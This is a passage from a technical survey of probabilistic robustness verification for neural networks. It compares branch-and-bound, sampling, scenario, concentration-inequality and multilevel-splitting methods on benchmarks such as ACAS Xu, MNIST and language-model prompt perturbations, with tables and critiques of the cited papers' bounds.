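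The other way is to fix a neuron's state by splitting the square into two halves, each of area 8. The first ReLU outputs zero in the half where x₁ + x₂ < 0, and x₁ + x₂ in the other, so only the second ReLU still needs a chord. When the first ReLU is off, the lower function is 1 − (x₁ − x₂)/2, which is positive on an area of 7. When it is on, the lower function is 1 − 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂, which is positive on an area of 3. The probability is therefore at least 10/16, or 62.5 percent. The upper functions are negative only in a corner of area 0.5, so the probability is at most 96.9 percent.

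The half where the first ReLU is on has the wider gap between its bounds, so the second cut splits that half by whether the other ReLU is on or off. The margin is then exactly linear in each of the two pieces, and it is positive on 6 of the half's 8 units of area. The bounds on the probability become 13/16 and 14/16.

| Cuts | Cutting the input region | Fixing neuron states |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 100% | 25 to 100% |
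| 1 | 50 to 100% | 62.5 to 96.9% |
| 2 | 50 to 100% | 81.3 to 87.5% |
| 3 | 50 to 87.5% | exactly 85.9% |

Neuron splitting tightens the bounds faster partly because it counts the share of an undecided piece on which the lower function is positive, whereas input splitting counts a rectangle only when all of it is safe or failing. Neuron splitting also finishes, because two neurons have only four on/off patterns. Input splitting never finishes here, because part of the boundary between safe and failing inputs runs diagonally. However, the probability of a rectangle is trivial to compute, while neuron splitting produces triangles and other polygons, whose probabilities are harder to compute. This extra difficulty is minor in two dimensions but severe with 784 inputs.

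### Boxes are easy to measure, but there are too many of them

*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025) presents PV, an algorithm that splits the input region into boxes (many-dimensional rectangles). PV always works on the undecided boxes with the highest probability and bounds the margin on each with CROWN. It chooses which side of a box to halve by quickly estimating how much each possible cut would improve the bounds.

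PV accepts any noise distribution that has a formula for the probability of a box. This covers independent inputs with standard distributions, mixtures of these, and Bayesian networks, which describe how variables depend on one another. Correlated Gaussian noise also works, because it is a linear function of independent Gaussian noise, and one can add that function to the network as an extra first layer.

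PV handles Gaussian noise by splitting the range of each unbounded input at 0, then at 1, 2, 4 and so on. The outermost boxes may never be decided, but undecided boxes don't count towards the lower bound, so the certificate remains valid.

The algorithm draws no samples. Boetius and colleagues prove that its bounds are always valid, apart from floating-point rounding errors, which their implementation does not account for. They also prove that the bounds converge to the true probability, provided that the margin has zero probability of exactly equaling the threshold and that the algorithm regularly cuts the longest side of a box. The version in their experiments chooses every cut by the quick estimate, so the convergence proof does not cover it, but they report that alternating between the two rules works about as well.

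The standard test is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks for avoiding collisions between crewless aircraft. Each has five inputs and six layers of 50 neurons. For three of the networks, Boetius and colleagues bounded the share of inputs on which the network breaks a safety rule, with inputs spread evenly over a given region. They used a desktop computer without a graphics card. For comparison, they quote exact values that another group computed on stronger hardware.

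| Network | After 10 seconds | After 1 minute | After 1 hour | Exact value (time taken) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,3 | 0.17 to 2.92% | 0.61 to 2.26% | 1.12 to 1.75% | 1.43% (8 h 46 min) |
| 4,9 | 0 to 3.31% | 0 to 1.55% | 0.08 to 0.29% | 0.15% (12 h 21 min) |
| 5,8 | 0.90 to 4.13% | 1.55 to 3.10% | 1.97 to 2.57% | 2.20% (4 h 35 min) |

Running the algorithm 360 times as long narrows the gap by a factor of between 4 and 16. A gap of half a percentage point is enough to check a tolerance of a few percent. But to certify a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the failing and undecided boxes together must hold no more than 0.01 percent of the probability. This is easy if no failures lie anywhere near the likely inputs, but otherwise looks far from feasible at this rate.

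The number of inputs is the main obstacle. Boetius and colleagues also built tests from US census data, in which a network predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 and the verifier checks whether its predictions treat men and women alike. For networks with ten neurons, PV solved every case with up to seven inputs in under 30 minutes, but did not finish the case with eight inputs within an hour. With four inputs, widening the network to 10,000 neurons barely changed the running time. However, the larger networks performed no better at this task, so their decision boundaries may have been as simple as those of the smaller ones.

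This helps explain why Ebrahim and colleagues gained only about 1 percent by splitting their 6 × 6 grid into 33 regions. Halving each of the 36 inputs once would produce 2³⁶ boxes, or about 69 billion.

### Using samples to choose the cuts

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, try to cut boxes near the boundary between safe and failing inputs rather than halfway along a side. They draw random points in a box, run the network on them, and preferentially keep those whose outputs are close to the threshold. They then fit a regression tree, a model that predicts a number through a series of yes-or-no questions such as "is x₃ below 0.4?". Each leaf of the tree corresponds to a smaller box, which they call a probabilistic hull, and they use CROWN to check whether the whole box is safe or failing.

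The samples only guide the search. An unlucky draw leads to badly placed cuts and a longer run, but it cannot make a bound false, because a box counts toward a bound only after CROWN has decided it. The method therefore has no sampling risk δ. It handles only Gaussian noise, and it starts from a box that contains more than 99.999 percent of the probability. The probability outside that box is left undecided, so the bounds are still valid.

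On nine ACAS Xu networks, Li and colleagues reached gaps of 1.5 to 7.6 percentage points in 47 to 386 seconds with a graphics card. ProbStar, a 2023 tool that tracks whole sets of inputs through the layers of a ReLU network, took 145 to 747 seconds and left gaps of 4.6 to 12 points. Plain branch and bound had not met the stopping rule after two hours, but it always halved the longest side, a cruder rule than the one Boetius and colleagues used. Their algorithm had narrowed the gap to about 1.6 points after one minute on the older desktop, though for other ACAS Xu networks and evenly spread noise. The advantage of Li and colleagues' method over a well-tuned input splitter may therefore be smaller than its advantage over plain branch and bound.

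Li and colleagues also tested a controller that lands a simulated rocket, with nine inputs and five layers of 20 neurons. They stopped splitting boxes that held less than 0.1 percent of the probability. The four runs took between 13 and 34 seconds and left gaps of 8, 23, 27 and 65 percentage points. A 65-point gap is almost useless for judging whether the controller is safe. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the number of boxes still grows exponentially as inputs are added, a problem known as the curse of dimensionality.

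### Splitting on neurons reaches thousands of inputs

For image classifiers, splitting on neurons is much more promising, because one cut can separate inputs along a direction that involves every pixel. Wang and Tsiotras (2025) developed *BaB-prob*, the first method to bound probabilities this way. As in the worked example, it splits on whether a pre-activation is negative or non-negative, recomputes the linear bounds, and adds up the probability bounds of all the pieces. It always splits the piece with the widest gap between its upper and lower probability bounds.

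In deeper layers, a condition such as z ≥ 0 on a neuron is not linear in the input, so BaB-prob replaces z with its linear bounds. To compute the lower bound on the probability, it requires z's lower linear bound to be non-negative, which is stricter than z ≥ 0; for the upper bound, it requires this only of z's upper linear bound, which is looser. Every piece is then defined by linear inequalities in the input, and the true probability lies between the two results.

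These replacements are exact if the algorithm fixes all the unstable neurons in one layer before moving to the next. This front-to-back order works best on fully connected networks. Convolutional networks can have tens of thousands of neurons in a layer. For them, Wang and Tsiotras get better results by choosing the neurons expected to most improve the margin's lower bound and skipping those whose own linear bounds are too loose. Once every neuron is fixed, the margin is linear in each piece and the two probability bounds coincide. Since there are finitely many neurons, the algorithm eventually gives the right answer for any ReLU network.

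Wang and Tsiotras asked whether the margin over one randomly chosen rival stays positive with probability at least 95 percent (η = 0.05). They allowed 120 seconds per problem. The table gives the share of problems each method decided. The PROVEN results come from their own reimplementation, and the BaB-prob results come from the better of two versions.

| Network | Inputs | PROVEN | Input splitting (PV) | BaB-prob |
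|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 10% | 92% | 48% |
| MNIST, 2 layers of 1,024 | 784 | 67% | 40% | 100% |
| MNIST, 10 layers of 1,024 | 784 | 7% | 7% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, 10 layers of 1,024 | 3,072 | 50% | 43% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, 4 convolutional layers of 32 channels | 3,072 | 3% | 0% | 33% |
| CIFAR-100, medium-sized networks | 3,072 | 49% | 7% | 57% |

Input splitting does much better than PROVEN on networks with five inputs, but on images it does no better and often worse. With 784 inputs, a few thousand splits barely shrink a box, so PV probably succeeds mainly when CROWN can prove the whole starting region safe. PROVEN can still give a useful bound on the probability when CROWN can't.

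BaB-prob is a large improvement on PROVEN, but the noise in these tests was weak. For MNIST, Wang and Tsiotras chose Gaussian noise that stays within a ball of radius 0.02 with probability 99.7 percent, and truncated it to that ball. If the ball is Euclidean and pixel values run from 0 to 1, each pixel's standard deviation is about 0.0007, or less than a fifth of one grey level. A certificate for the original Gaussian noise would have to subtract the missing 0.3 percent, which is within a tolerance of 5 percent but exceeds a tolerance of 0.01 percent.

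### Where samples enter the guarantee

BaB-prob needs no samples in theory, but computing the probability that high-dimensional Gaussian noise satisfies dozens of linear inequalities takes too long, so Wang and Tsiotras estimated each piece's probability from 100,000 random draws. Unlike the guarantee of Li and colleagues, theirs depends on the draws. An unlucky set can lead BaB-prob to certify a network that misses the requirement, so the published results carry a sampling risk δ. Wang and Tsiotras calculate that δ was below 10⁻⁴ in more than 99.5 percent of the problems they solved.

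That calculation is probably too optimistic. It treats the final set of pieces as fixed in advance, but the algorithm checks its estimate after every round of splitting and stops when the result looks conclusive. Each check is another chance for a random fluctuation to end the search. With 1,000 checks at a risk of 10⁻⁴ each, the total risk could be as high as 10 percent. Limiting the risk to 10⁻⁷ per check would bring the total back to at most 10⁻⁴, and the number of samples required grows only logarithmically as the allowed risk shrinks.

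### Bounding the whole distribution

The methods so far compute or bound the probability for a single threshold. One could instead compute the margin's entire cumulative distribution function, F(r) = P[g(X) ≤ r], which gives the probability for every threshold. It also gives the margin level r̄(η) that the network reaches with probability 1 − η. If an upper bound on F(r) is at most η, then r̄(η) is at least r.

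Wang and Tsiotras describe two earlier attempts to analyse the output distribution that did not scale. In 2019, Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas replaced the activation functions with quadratic constraints, which turns the question into a semidefinite program, a type of optimisation problem over matrices. This method ran out of memory on every MNIST and CIFAR-10 problem in Wang and Tsiotras's tests. In 2023, Pilipovsky and colleagues computed the distribution using characteristic functions, which are Fourier transforms of probability distributions. These turn sums of independent variables into products, but the method assumes that the neurons in each layer are independent, which is generally false because they share inputs.

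Kofnov, Kapla and colleagues (2025) avoid that assumption in *Exact Upper and Lower Bounds for the Output Distribution of Neural Networks*. A ReLU network divides its input region into polytopes (regions with flat sides) and is linear on each one. For every polytope, they find the part where the output is at most r, cut it into simplices (triangles in two dimensions, tetrahedra in three), and integrate the noise density over each simplex. If the density is a polynomial on each of finitely many pieces of a bounded box, a known formula gives each integral exactly, and the sum of the integrals is the exact value of F(r). Uniform noise meets this condition, as do some bell-shaped distributions with a bounded range.

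For other continuous densities, they bound the density above and below by constants on small simplices. For smooth activation functions such as tanh, they build one ReLU network that lies above the original and one that lies below. CROWN bounds each neuron with one line above and one below, but this construction can use any number of line segments, so its bounds converge to the true distribution. The guarantee covers only noise inside the chosen box, so the tails of a Gaussian must again be accounted for separately.

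Kofnov and colleagues tested small networks, such as one with layers of 32, 16 and 8 neurons, and let only one to three inputs vary at random. They report no running times. The average distance between the upper and lower curves ranged from 0.008 to 7.6 percentage points. To check the bounds, they estimated each distribution from 100 million random samples. For the 32-16-8 network, an average of 7 out of 20 points on the sampled curve lay outside the guaranteed bounds. They attribute this to random error in places where the curve is nearly flat and the bounds are extremely tight.

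The four methods compare as follows. The gaps are not directly comparable, since the noise and the networks differ.

| Method | Noise allowed | Largest tests | Time | Gap reached | Role of samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input splitting (Boetius and colleagues) | any with a formula for the probability of a box | 8 inputs; 10,000 neurons with 4 inputs | seconds to over an hour | 0.2 to 0.6 points on ACAS Xu after an hour | none |
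| Regression-tree hulls (Li and colleagues) | Gaussian | 9 inputs, 5 layers of 20 | 13 to 386 seconds with parallel computing | 1.5 to 65 points | guide the search |
| Neuron splitting (Wang and Tsiotras) | general in theory, truncated Gaussian in the tests | 3,072 inputs, 10 layers of 1,024 | limit of 120 seconds | not reported, only a yes or no at 95% | enter the guarantee |
| Whole distribution (Kofnov and colleagues) | continuous density on a bounded box | 3 random inputs, layers of 32, 16 and 8 | not reported | 0.008 to 7.6 points on average | none |

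### Why exact answers are out of reach for large networks

Computing the probability exactly is hard partly because a network can have so many linear pieces. Kofnov and colleagues cite a result that the number of pieces can grow in proportion to the network's width raised to the power of the number of inputs times the number of layers. For three layers of 12 neurons and two inputs, this is 12⁶, or about 3 million. Doubling the number of inputs squares that figure. Real networks usually have far fewer pieces than this, but an exact method has to account for every piece with nonzero probability.

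Integrating over a single piece is also hard when there are many inputs. The standard way of cutting an n-dimensional cube into simplices produces n! simplices, which is 6 for three inputs but 3.6 million for ten. A piece bounded by hundreds of neurons has a much more complicated shape than a cube. Boetius and colleagues give this difficulty as the reason neuron splitting, which the best worst-case verifiers rely on, is hard to use for probabilities.

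A better algorithm is unlikely to remove the difficulty altogether. When each input can take only finitely many values, the failure probability under uniform noise is the number of inputs that violate a safety rule divided by the total number of inputs. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) prove in *The #DNN-Verification Problem* that counting the violating inputs is #P-complete, which makes it as hard as counting all the solutions of any problem whose solutions are easy to check.

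The proof starts from an earlier construction that turns a logical formula into a network. Each assignment of true and false values that satisfies the formula corresponds to exactly one unsafe input, so a fast algorithm for counting unsafe inputs would also give a fast way to count satisfying assignments. No fast algorithm for that is known, and most complexity theorists believe none exists.

Marzari and colleagues also give an exact counting algorithm, which keeps halving the input region until every part is entirely safe or entirely unsafe. On a toy network with two inputs and a grid of 10,201 points, it finds that 8,951 are unsafe, a failure rate of 87.7 percent. They report that the algorithm is intractable for even moderately large networks. But Boetius and colleagues point out that the hardness result does not determine which problems are solvable in practice. Verification also rarely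 requires the exact probability, since it is enough to show that the failure rate is below η.

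## Can random samples replace the analysis of the network?

The methods so far take the network apart, neuron by neuron or box by box. A much simpler approach is to draw N independent random disturbances, run the network on each one and look at the margins. Suppose that all N margins exceed the threshold a. If the true failure probability were η or more, the chance of such a clean result would be at most (1 − η)^N. So anyone who draws enough samples to satisfy

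(1 − η)^N ≤ δ, which means N ≥ ln(1/δ) / (−ln(1 − η)) ≈ ln(1/δ)/η,

can state that the failure probability is below η, with a sampling risk of δ. For η = 0.001 and δ = 10⁻⁵ this takes 11,508 samples.

The number of samples required is the same for a network with five inputs as for one with five million. The disturbances of different pixels may depend on each other in any way, so the method can handle brightness changes and rotations. It requires a way to draw samples of the noise, but no formula for it. Covering every rival class requires no extra samples, because one can record the lowest of the nine margins on each run and test that single number.

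Cutting the sampling risk δ from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹⁰ only doubles N, but N grows much faster as the tolerance η shrinks, because it is proportional to 1/η. PROVEN's usual tolerance of 10⁻⁴ would take about 115,000 samples per image. The sampling risks also add up over many certificates. An engineer who certifies 10,000 images at δ = 10⁻⁵ each accepts a chance of up to 10 percent that at least one certificate is false.

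The rule also rejects many good networks. A network that fails once in 10,000 draws is ten times better than η = 0.001 requires, but it gets through 11,508 draws without a failure only 32 percent of the time. Drawing more samples and allowing a few failures remedies this. With 25,026 samples, for instance, the tester can allow up to six failures and still keep the sampling risk below 10⁻⁵, and the same network then passes 99 percent of the time. The tester has to choose the number of allowed failures before looking at the results.

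### The scenario method

The zero-failure rule gives only a yes-or-no result for one threshold. Anderson and Sojoudi instead use samples to find a lower bound on r̄(η), the margin that the network reaches with probability 1 − η. They do this with scenario optimisation, a technique from control theory that replaces a constraint on a probability with one ordinary constraint for each random sample.

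They start with a family of sets in the space of the network's outputs, where p numbers, collected in a vector θ, describe each set. A ball in a ten-dimensional output space, for example, has ten coordinates for its centre and one for its radius, so p = 11. The method then solves

maximise (lowest margin on the set) − λ · (size of the set),

subject to the set containing all N sampled outputs.

The weight λ is zero or more, and a larger λ favours a smaller set. If the problem is convex and

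N ≥ (2/η)(ln(1/δ) + p),

then with confidence 1 − δ the set contains a new random output with probability at least 1 − η. The lowest margin on the set is then a valid lower bound on r̄(η). The term p pays for the fact that the set was fitted to the samples. A flexible shape can wrap itself closely around the outputs it has seen and miss many of the others.

A set that describes the outputs well may still fail to certify that they are safe. Anderson and Sojoudi show this with a two-input network whose outputs fill a triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 1), where an output is safe if its second coordinate is at least −0.5. Every output is safe, but the smallest circle around the triangle, with centre (1, 0) and radius 1, reaches down to −1, which is in the unsafe region. A larger circle placed higher up describes the outputs less precisely but stays within the safe region and so certifies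 them.

Half-spaces are the best family of sets for certification alone, and they give the optimisation a closed-form solution, in which the lower bound on r̄(η) is the lowest margin in the sample. Anderson and Sojoudi show that p = 1 is enough here, so η = 0.001 and δ = 10⁻⁵ require 25,026 samples.

The scenario bound's 25,026 samples are more than twice the 11,508 of the zero-failure rule, but 11,508 are enough for both. The lowest sampled margin can exceed r̄(η) only if all N draws land above r̄(η), which has a probability of at most (1 − η)^N. With 25,026 samples, the sampling risk is therefore about 10⁻¹¹. Someone who has already drawn that many could report the seventh-lowest margin instead of the lowest, which gives a higher bound and still keeps the risk below 10⁻⁵.

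Zakrzewski proposed almost the same test in 2004, in a Bayesian form whose prior treats all failure probabilities as equally likely. Anderson and Sojoudi consider it an advantage that their method needs no such prior. But the plain zero-failure argument doesn't need one either, and it gives practically the same sample size as Zakrzewski's test.

They also use more samples than necessary when there are several rival classes, because they solve a separate problem for each rival, with fresh samples and with η and δ divided by the number of rivals. For nine rivals this takes about 2.4 million samples, whereas testing the lowest of the nine margins takes 11,508.

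The strength of the approach is that it applies to many kinds of problems. In one example, a system of ten linked components has a neural network controller that loses each of its links at random with a probability of 20 percent. Linear bounds over a ball of inputs are little help here, because the noise is discrete and acts on the controller's structure. Anderson and Sojoudi use 581 simulated runs to certify that one component ends in its safe range at least 95 percent of the time.

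All of this assumes the samples come from the noise the system will meet in use. Anderson and Sojoudi relax this slightly. If engineers can list a finite number of possible noise distributions, they can sample from each, with δ divided by the length of the list. They then keep the lowest bound, which doesn't cover noise that isn't on the list.

### The comparison with PROVEN

Anderson and Sojoudi tested the closed-form version against PROVEN on PROVEN's own pretrained networks, with noise drawn uniformly from an ℓ∞ ball. The table gives each method's lower bound on r̄(0.001) for a handwritten-digit network with three layers of 1,024 neurons. Each bound is averaged over ten images, with one randomly chosen rival class per image.

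| Radius | PROVEN | Lowest of 25,026 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 68.87 | 36.86 |
| 0.024 (certified worst-case radius) | 44.14 | 35.97 |
| 0.05 | −111.09 | 34.32 |
| 0.1 | −729.24 | 31.10 |
| 0.5 | −6872.3 | 6.89 |

Both methods took at most two to three seconds per image on a laptop. At radius 0.5 the sampled bound is still positive on average, although two of the ten images did not get a certificate. PROVEN's bound is too low to be informative. Raising η from 0.001 to 0.25 lifts it by only 30, to −6842.5, so the linear functions again limit the bound.

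Part of the gain comes from a real difference between random and worst-case disturbances. For two small networks with 20 neurons per layer, Anderson and Sojoudi computed the exact minimum adversarial distortion, which averages about 0.07. The sampled method certified all ten images at a radius of 0.1, which is larger than the average distortion an attacker needs to make the network pick the chosen rival class.

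The row for radius 0.01 can't be right. Both columns are meant to be lower bounds on the same quantile, but PROVEN's bound, 68.87, is nearly twice as high as the other. If the margin exceeded 68.87 in 99.9 percent of draws, the lowest of 101 draws would exceed it nine times out of ten. Anderson and Sojoudi ran the test with 101 draws, for η = 0.25, and the lowest margin averaged 37.12. The lowest of 25,026 draws is only 0.26 below that, so the samples hardly vary and chance can't explain the gap.

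Anderson and Sojoudi remark that PROVEN's bound is "tighter for small radii", but they don't explain in the text or the appendices how a valid bound could be so much higher. PROVEN's figure is higher at the smallest radius on all five ReLU networks, by factors of 1.5 to 1.9, whereas there should be gaps in both directions if the two programs had merely drawn different rival classes at random. On randomly generated linear classifiers, the two methods agree almost exactly, at 1.96 and 1.97. Together, these results suggest a systematic difference in how the programs scaled the margin or picked the rival class on the pretrained networks.

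So the table doesn't reliably show which method is tighter at small radii. Its main result still holds, because rescaling cannot make −6872.3 positive, and a different rival would shift the margin by tens rather than thousands.

The comparison also shows why fitting a linear function to the samples is a bad idea. DeepPAC (2021) fits one and then minimises it over the ball. The function has a coefficient for every input and every rival class, all of which count towards p. By the formula that Anderson and Sojoudi quote, a digit classifier would need about 14 million samples at η = 0.001. In their test on a small network with two inputs, DeepPAC also stopped certifying at smaller radii than the method that uses the lowest sampled margin, because a linear function fits poorly over a large ball.

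### Putting estimated averages into an inequality

The sampling methods above need large samples when the tolerance is small. Other methods are meant to avoid this by estimating a few properties of the margin from a modest sample and putting them into a concentration inequality, which bounds the probability of rare events.

Pautov and colleagues took this route in 2022 with CC-Cert, named after the Chernoff–Cramér bound. Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025), in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, describe it as a way to estimate how often a model fails when the attack comes from a given distribution. The bound is the first step in the proof of Hoeffding's inequality. For any λ > 0,

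P[g(X) ≤ a] ≤ E[exp(λ(a − g(X)))].

Hoeffding's proof needs independence to bound the average on the right, but CC-Cert estimates it from random draws instead.

The rare bad draws contribute most to this average, and a sample may not contain any. Suppose the margin is −1 in one draw out of 10,000 and +1 otherwise, with a = 0. The best bound from the true average is 2 percent. But a sample of 1,000 draws contains no failure 90 percent of the time, and the estimated average is then exp(−λ), which becomes arbitrarily small as λ increases. The estimated bound could be one in a billion when the true failure probability is one in 10,000. A sound certificate therefore needs a further argument that limits the chance of underestimating the average. Under the zero-failure rule with δ = 10⁻⁵, the same 1,000 draws without a failure show only that the failure probability is below 1.2 percent.

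### Margin certificates for language models

Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, apply concentration inequalities to the margins of language models. They ask whether a model keeps giving the right answer when someone changes a prompt but not its meaning, for example by renumbering the options or adding typing errors and invisible characters. They consider classification tasks in which the first word fragment of the answer decides the class.

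Their margin differs slightly from g. It compares the correct class, rather than the predicted one, with its closest rival and divides the difference in scores by the norm of the difference in weights. This gives the distance to the decision boundary in the space of the last layer's input features. Changing the prompt changes these features and therefore the margin.

Changes to prompts don't produce independent or evenly spread noise in that space. Zhou and colleagues handle this by choosing a box of disturbances and making two assumptions. The real noise leaves the box with a probability of at most β, and it is at most K times as likely as evenly spread noise to land in any given part of the box. Let μ and ν be the mean and variance of the shift in the margin under evenly spread noise, and let c be the largest shift, up or down, that any disturbance in the box can cause. Their theorem certifies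 a failure probability of at most η if

margin > −μ + min(ξ_H, ξ_B), with κ = ln(K/(η − β)).

The Hoeffding form is ξ_H = c√(2κ). The Bernstein form, which also uses the variance, is

ξ_B = γ + √(γ² + 2κν), with γ = 2cκ/3.

The theorem is correct, but at the tolerance used in the experiments, η = 0.1, it has no advantage over a worst-case check. The box contains at least a fraction 1 − β of the real noise, so K is at least 1 − β and κ is at least ln 10, or 2.3. This makes ξ_H at least 2.15c and ξ_B at least 3.07c. Since μ is at most c, the theorem requires a margin of more than 1.14c. But no disturbance in the box can lower the margin by more than c, so any margin above c is safe throughout the box.

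The theorem applies the inequalities to a single variable, the total shift in the margin, so there are no separate terms to cancel each other out. The same was true of the earlier example of a classifier with all its weight on one pixel.

Zhou and colleagues report results for the Hoeffding form and for a version based on Chebyshev's inequality, which needs only the mean and variance. They tested three open-weight models with seven or eight billion parameters, before and after "debiasing", a correction fitted by linear regression that subtracts the average shift the changes cause in the model's scores. The table gives the average percentage of prompts certified at η = 0.1.

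| Model and type of change | Chebyshev, before → after | Hoeffding, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, format | 7.9 → 17.4 | 0 → 6.9 |
| Olmo, format | 8.9 → 36.4 | 3.9 → 17.0 |
| Qwen, format | 9.4 → 55.7 | 0 → 27.4 |
| Llama, text | 20.7 → 29.5 | 4.8 → 6.2 |
| Olmo, text | 8.8 → 13.5 | 2.7 → 1.6 |
| Qwen, text | 32.4 → 63.8 | 12.4 → 31.0 |

Debiasing helps in most cases, though it usually lowers accuracy somewhat on unchanged prompts. The rates before debiasing are low partly because Zhou and colleagues kept only tasks where the changes had reduced accuracy by more than 1 percent.

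The certificates depend on estimates from random samples, and the theorem doesn't include the risk that those estimates are wrong. Zhou and colleagues estimate the ends of each box from half of the changed prompts and check the result on the other half. For format changes, this appears to leave 35 prompts for the estimate. With 95 percent confidence, we can conclude from 35 draws only that fewer than about 8 percent of further changes will push the margin below the lowest value seen, which is most of the 10 percent allowed for all failures. The paper gives no values for the constant behind K.

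The simplified formula for linear layers also gives the wrong mean for noise spread evenly on an interval from l to u. It uses (u − l)/2, but the mean is (l + u)/2, and the two agree only if l is zero. This error matters because the paper is about steady downward shifts in the margin. Suppose the changes always lower the margin, by an amount spread evenly between 0 and 1. The printed formula then certifies a margin of 0.6 at η = 0.1, although 40 percent of the changes would make the answer wrong.

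Even so, average accuracy on changed versions of the certified prompts was at least 98 percent before debiasing and at least 91 percent after it, for every model and task with any certificates. This makes the certificates good predictors of robustness, but the held-out test supports them more than the theorem does.

Zhou and colleagues also extend the guarantee from single prompts to new prompts from the same source. If a share q of m test prompts has a certificate, then with 95 percent confidence the model answers a new, randomly changed prompt correctly with a probability of at least

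0.9 × (q − √(ln 40/(2m))).

With m = 70, the guarantee cannot exceed 75 percent, even if every test prompt has a certificate. On one task where debiased Qwen answered all the changed prompts correctly, the guarantee was 70 percent.

### Putting sampled ranges into linear bounds

Sampling can also be combined with linear bounds. Anderson and Sojoudi tried replacing a network's later layers with linear bounds and sampling only the earlier layers, which made sampling up to almost 100 times faster on deep random networks. PT-LiRPA, by Marzari and colleagues, keeps the linear bounds for the whole network but takes the range of each neuron from samples.

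PT-LiRPA draws random points from the ball and records the lowest and highest pre-activation of every neuron. It uses these as l and u in place of CROWN's wider ranges, which tightens the linear functions. In a worked example with two inputs and four hidden neurons, the true minimum of the output is −33. CROWN's lower bound is −42, and using sampled ranges raises it to −34.4.

In tests on digit and photo classifiers, Marzari and colleagues report larger certified radii than two other probabilistic methods. Their radii are up to 3.31 times as large as those from PROVEN and up to 2.26 times as large as those from randomized smoothing, which adds noise to the input and takes a majority vote. They are also up to 3.62 times as large as those from worst-case verifiers. But the methods guarantee different things, so a larger radius isn't necessarily a better result. Marzari and colleagues state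 a confidence of at least 99 percent, which has to hold for thousands of sampled ranges at once.

Marzari and colleagues give two versions of the guarantee. The weaker one says that, with confidence ψ, the lower linear function is valid for at least a share R of the points in the ball. For a network with m neurons they require

n ≥ ln(1 − ψ^(1/m)) / ln(1 − (1 − R)/m)

samples per neuron, with a fresh set for each neuron. The formula divides both the allowed share of bad points and the allowed risk among the neurons, which is the right idea. It does contain a small error, because it comes from a rule for one end of a range and PT-LiRPA uses both ends. For a single neuron with R = 0.999 and ψ = 0.99, it gives 4,603 samples, and the actual confidence is then about 94 percent. Some 6,600 samples would restore the 99 percent.

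Combining neurons is a much more serious problem. For a network with two layers of 1,024 neurons, R = 0.999 and ψ = 0.99, the formula requires 25 million samples per neuron, or 51 billion in total. Using the same samples for every neuron would reduce the total to 25 million, since adding up the risks doesn't require independence. Even in the worked example, Marzari and colleagues describe 10,000 samples as sufficient for four neurons, but their formula requires about 24,000 for each.

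The weaker guarantee is about random points in the ball, and the zero-failure rule provides it directly, without ranges or linear functions. If 4,603 random points all have a positive margin, then with 99 percent confidence at least 99.9 percent of the ball does too.

The stronger version is meant to hold for every point in the ball, which would make it a worst-case guarantee with a small sampling risk. It uses extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest and smallest values in a sample, to estimate how far the true minimum lies below the lowest sample. If Y₁ and Y₂ are the two lowest values, Marzari and colleagues lower the range by

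(Y₂ − Y₁) / ((1 − p)^(−a) − 1),

where a describes how quickly the distribution thins out towards its minimum. They do the same at the upper end. Each range then has a risk of 2p, and adding these up gives a joint confidence of 1 − 2mp.

The worked example shows that the correction can be too small. Two of the four corrected ranges miss possible values. One ends at 6.99, although the neuron's pre-activation can reach 7, and another ends at 19.92, although the pre-activation can reach 20. The exponent in the formula also seems to be inverted. If the chance of landing within a distance x of the minimum grows like xᵃ, the standard derivation gives an exponent of −1/a instead of the formula's −a, which makes the correction larger when a is above 1.

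In a large network, the stronger guarantee forces a choice between a narrow range and high joint confidence. For 2,048 neurons and a joint confidence of 99 percent, p must be about 2.4 × 10⁻⁶, and the printed formula then multiplies the gap between the two lowest samples by roughly 410,000/a. Take the earlier first-layer neuron with 784 weights of +1 or −1. Its pre-activation can move by 784ρ in either direction, but a million uniform random draws typically reach only about 79ρ, and the gap between the two lowest is around 3ρ. Even with a as large as 784, the correction would add some 1,600ρ and make the range wider than the exact one, which can be found with simple arithmetic. A larger p keeps the range narrow but loses the joint confidence.

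## How can very rare errors be estimated from few samples?

Plain sampling becomes impractical when the tolerated failure probability is very small. At η = 10⁻⁹ and a sampling risk of 10⁻⁵, the zero-failure rule requires 11.5 billion runs of the network for each image. Levy and Katz consider probabilities this small because aviation guidance limits the most severe failures to 10⁻⁹ per operating hour.

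Two main methods reduce the number of runs needed. Multilevel splitting moves the samples towards the failures in stages. RoMA, the method of Levy and Katz, draws ordinary samples, fits a normal distribution to them and estimates the failure probability from the tail of that distribution.

### Lowering the threshold in stages

Kahn and Harris introduced multilevel splitting in 1951. According to *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020), researchers have since used it to estimate how often self-driving software fails. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues adapted it to neural networks in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018).

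Let g(X) be the lowest of the margins over all rival classes, and choose thresholds L₁ > L₂ > … that end at zero. A margin at or below one threshold is also below all the higher ones, so

P[g(X) ≤ 0] = P[g(X) ≤ L₁] × P[g(X) ≤ L₂ | g(X) ≤ L₁] × … × P[g(X) ≤ 0 | g(X) ≤ L_K−1].

Each factor can be large enough to estimate from a modest sample, even if the product is tiny.

The algorithm first draws N disturbances and sets L₁ so that a tenth of their margins lie at or below it. It discards the disturbances with margins above L₁ and refills the sample with copies of the rest. Then it moves each copy at random many times, rejecting any move that would raise the margin above L₁ or take the disturbance outside the ball. If the noise isn't uniform, a further acceptance rule keeps likely disturbances more common than unlikely ones. After enough moves, the sample looks like fresh noise restricted to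 margins of at most L₁, and the next stage can begin.

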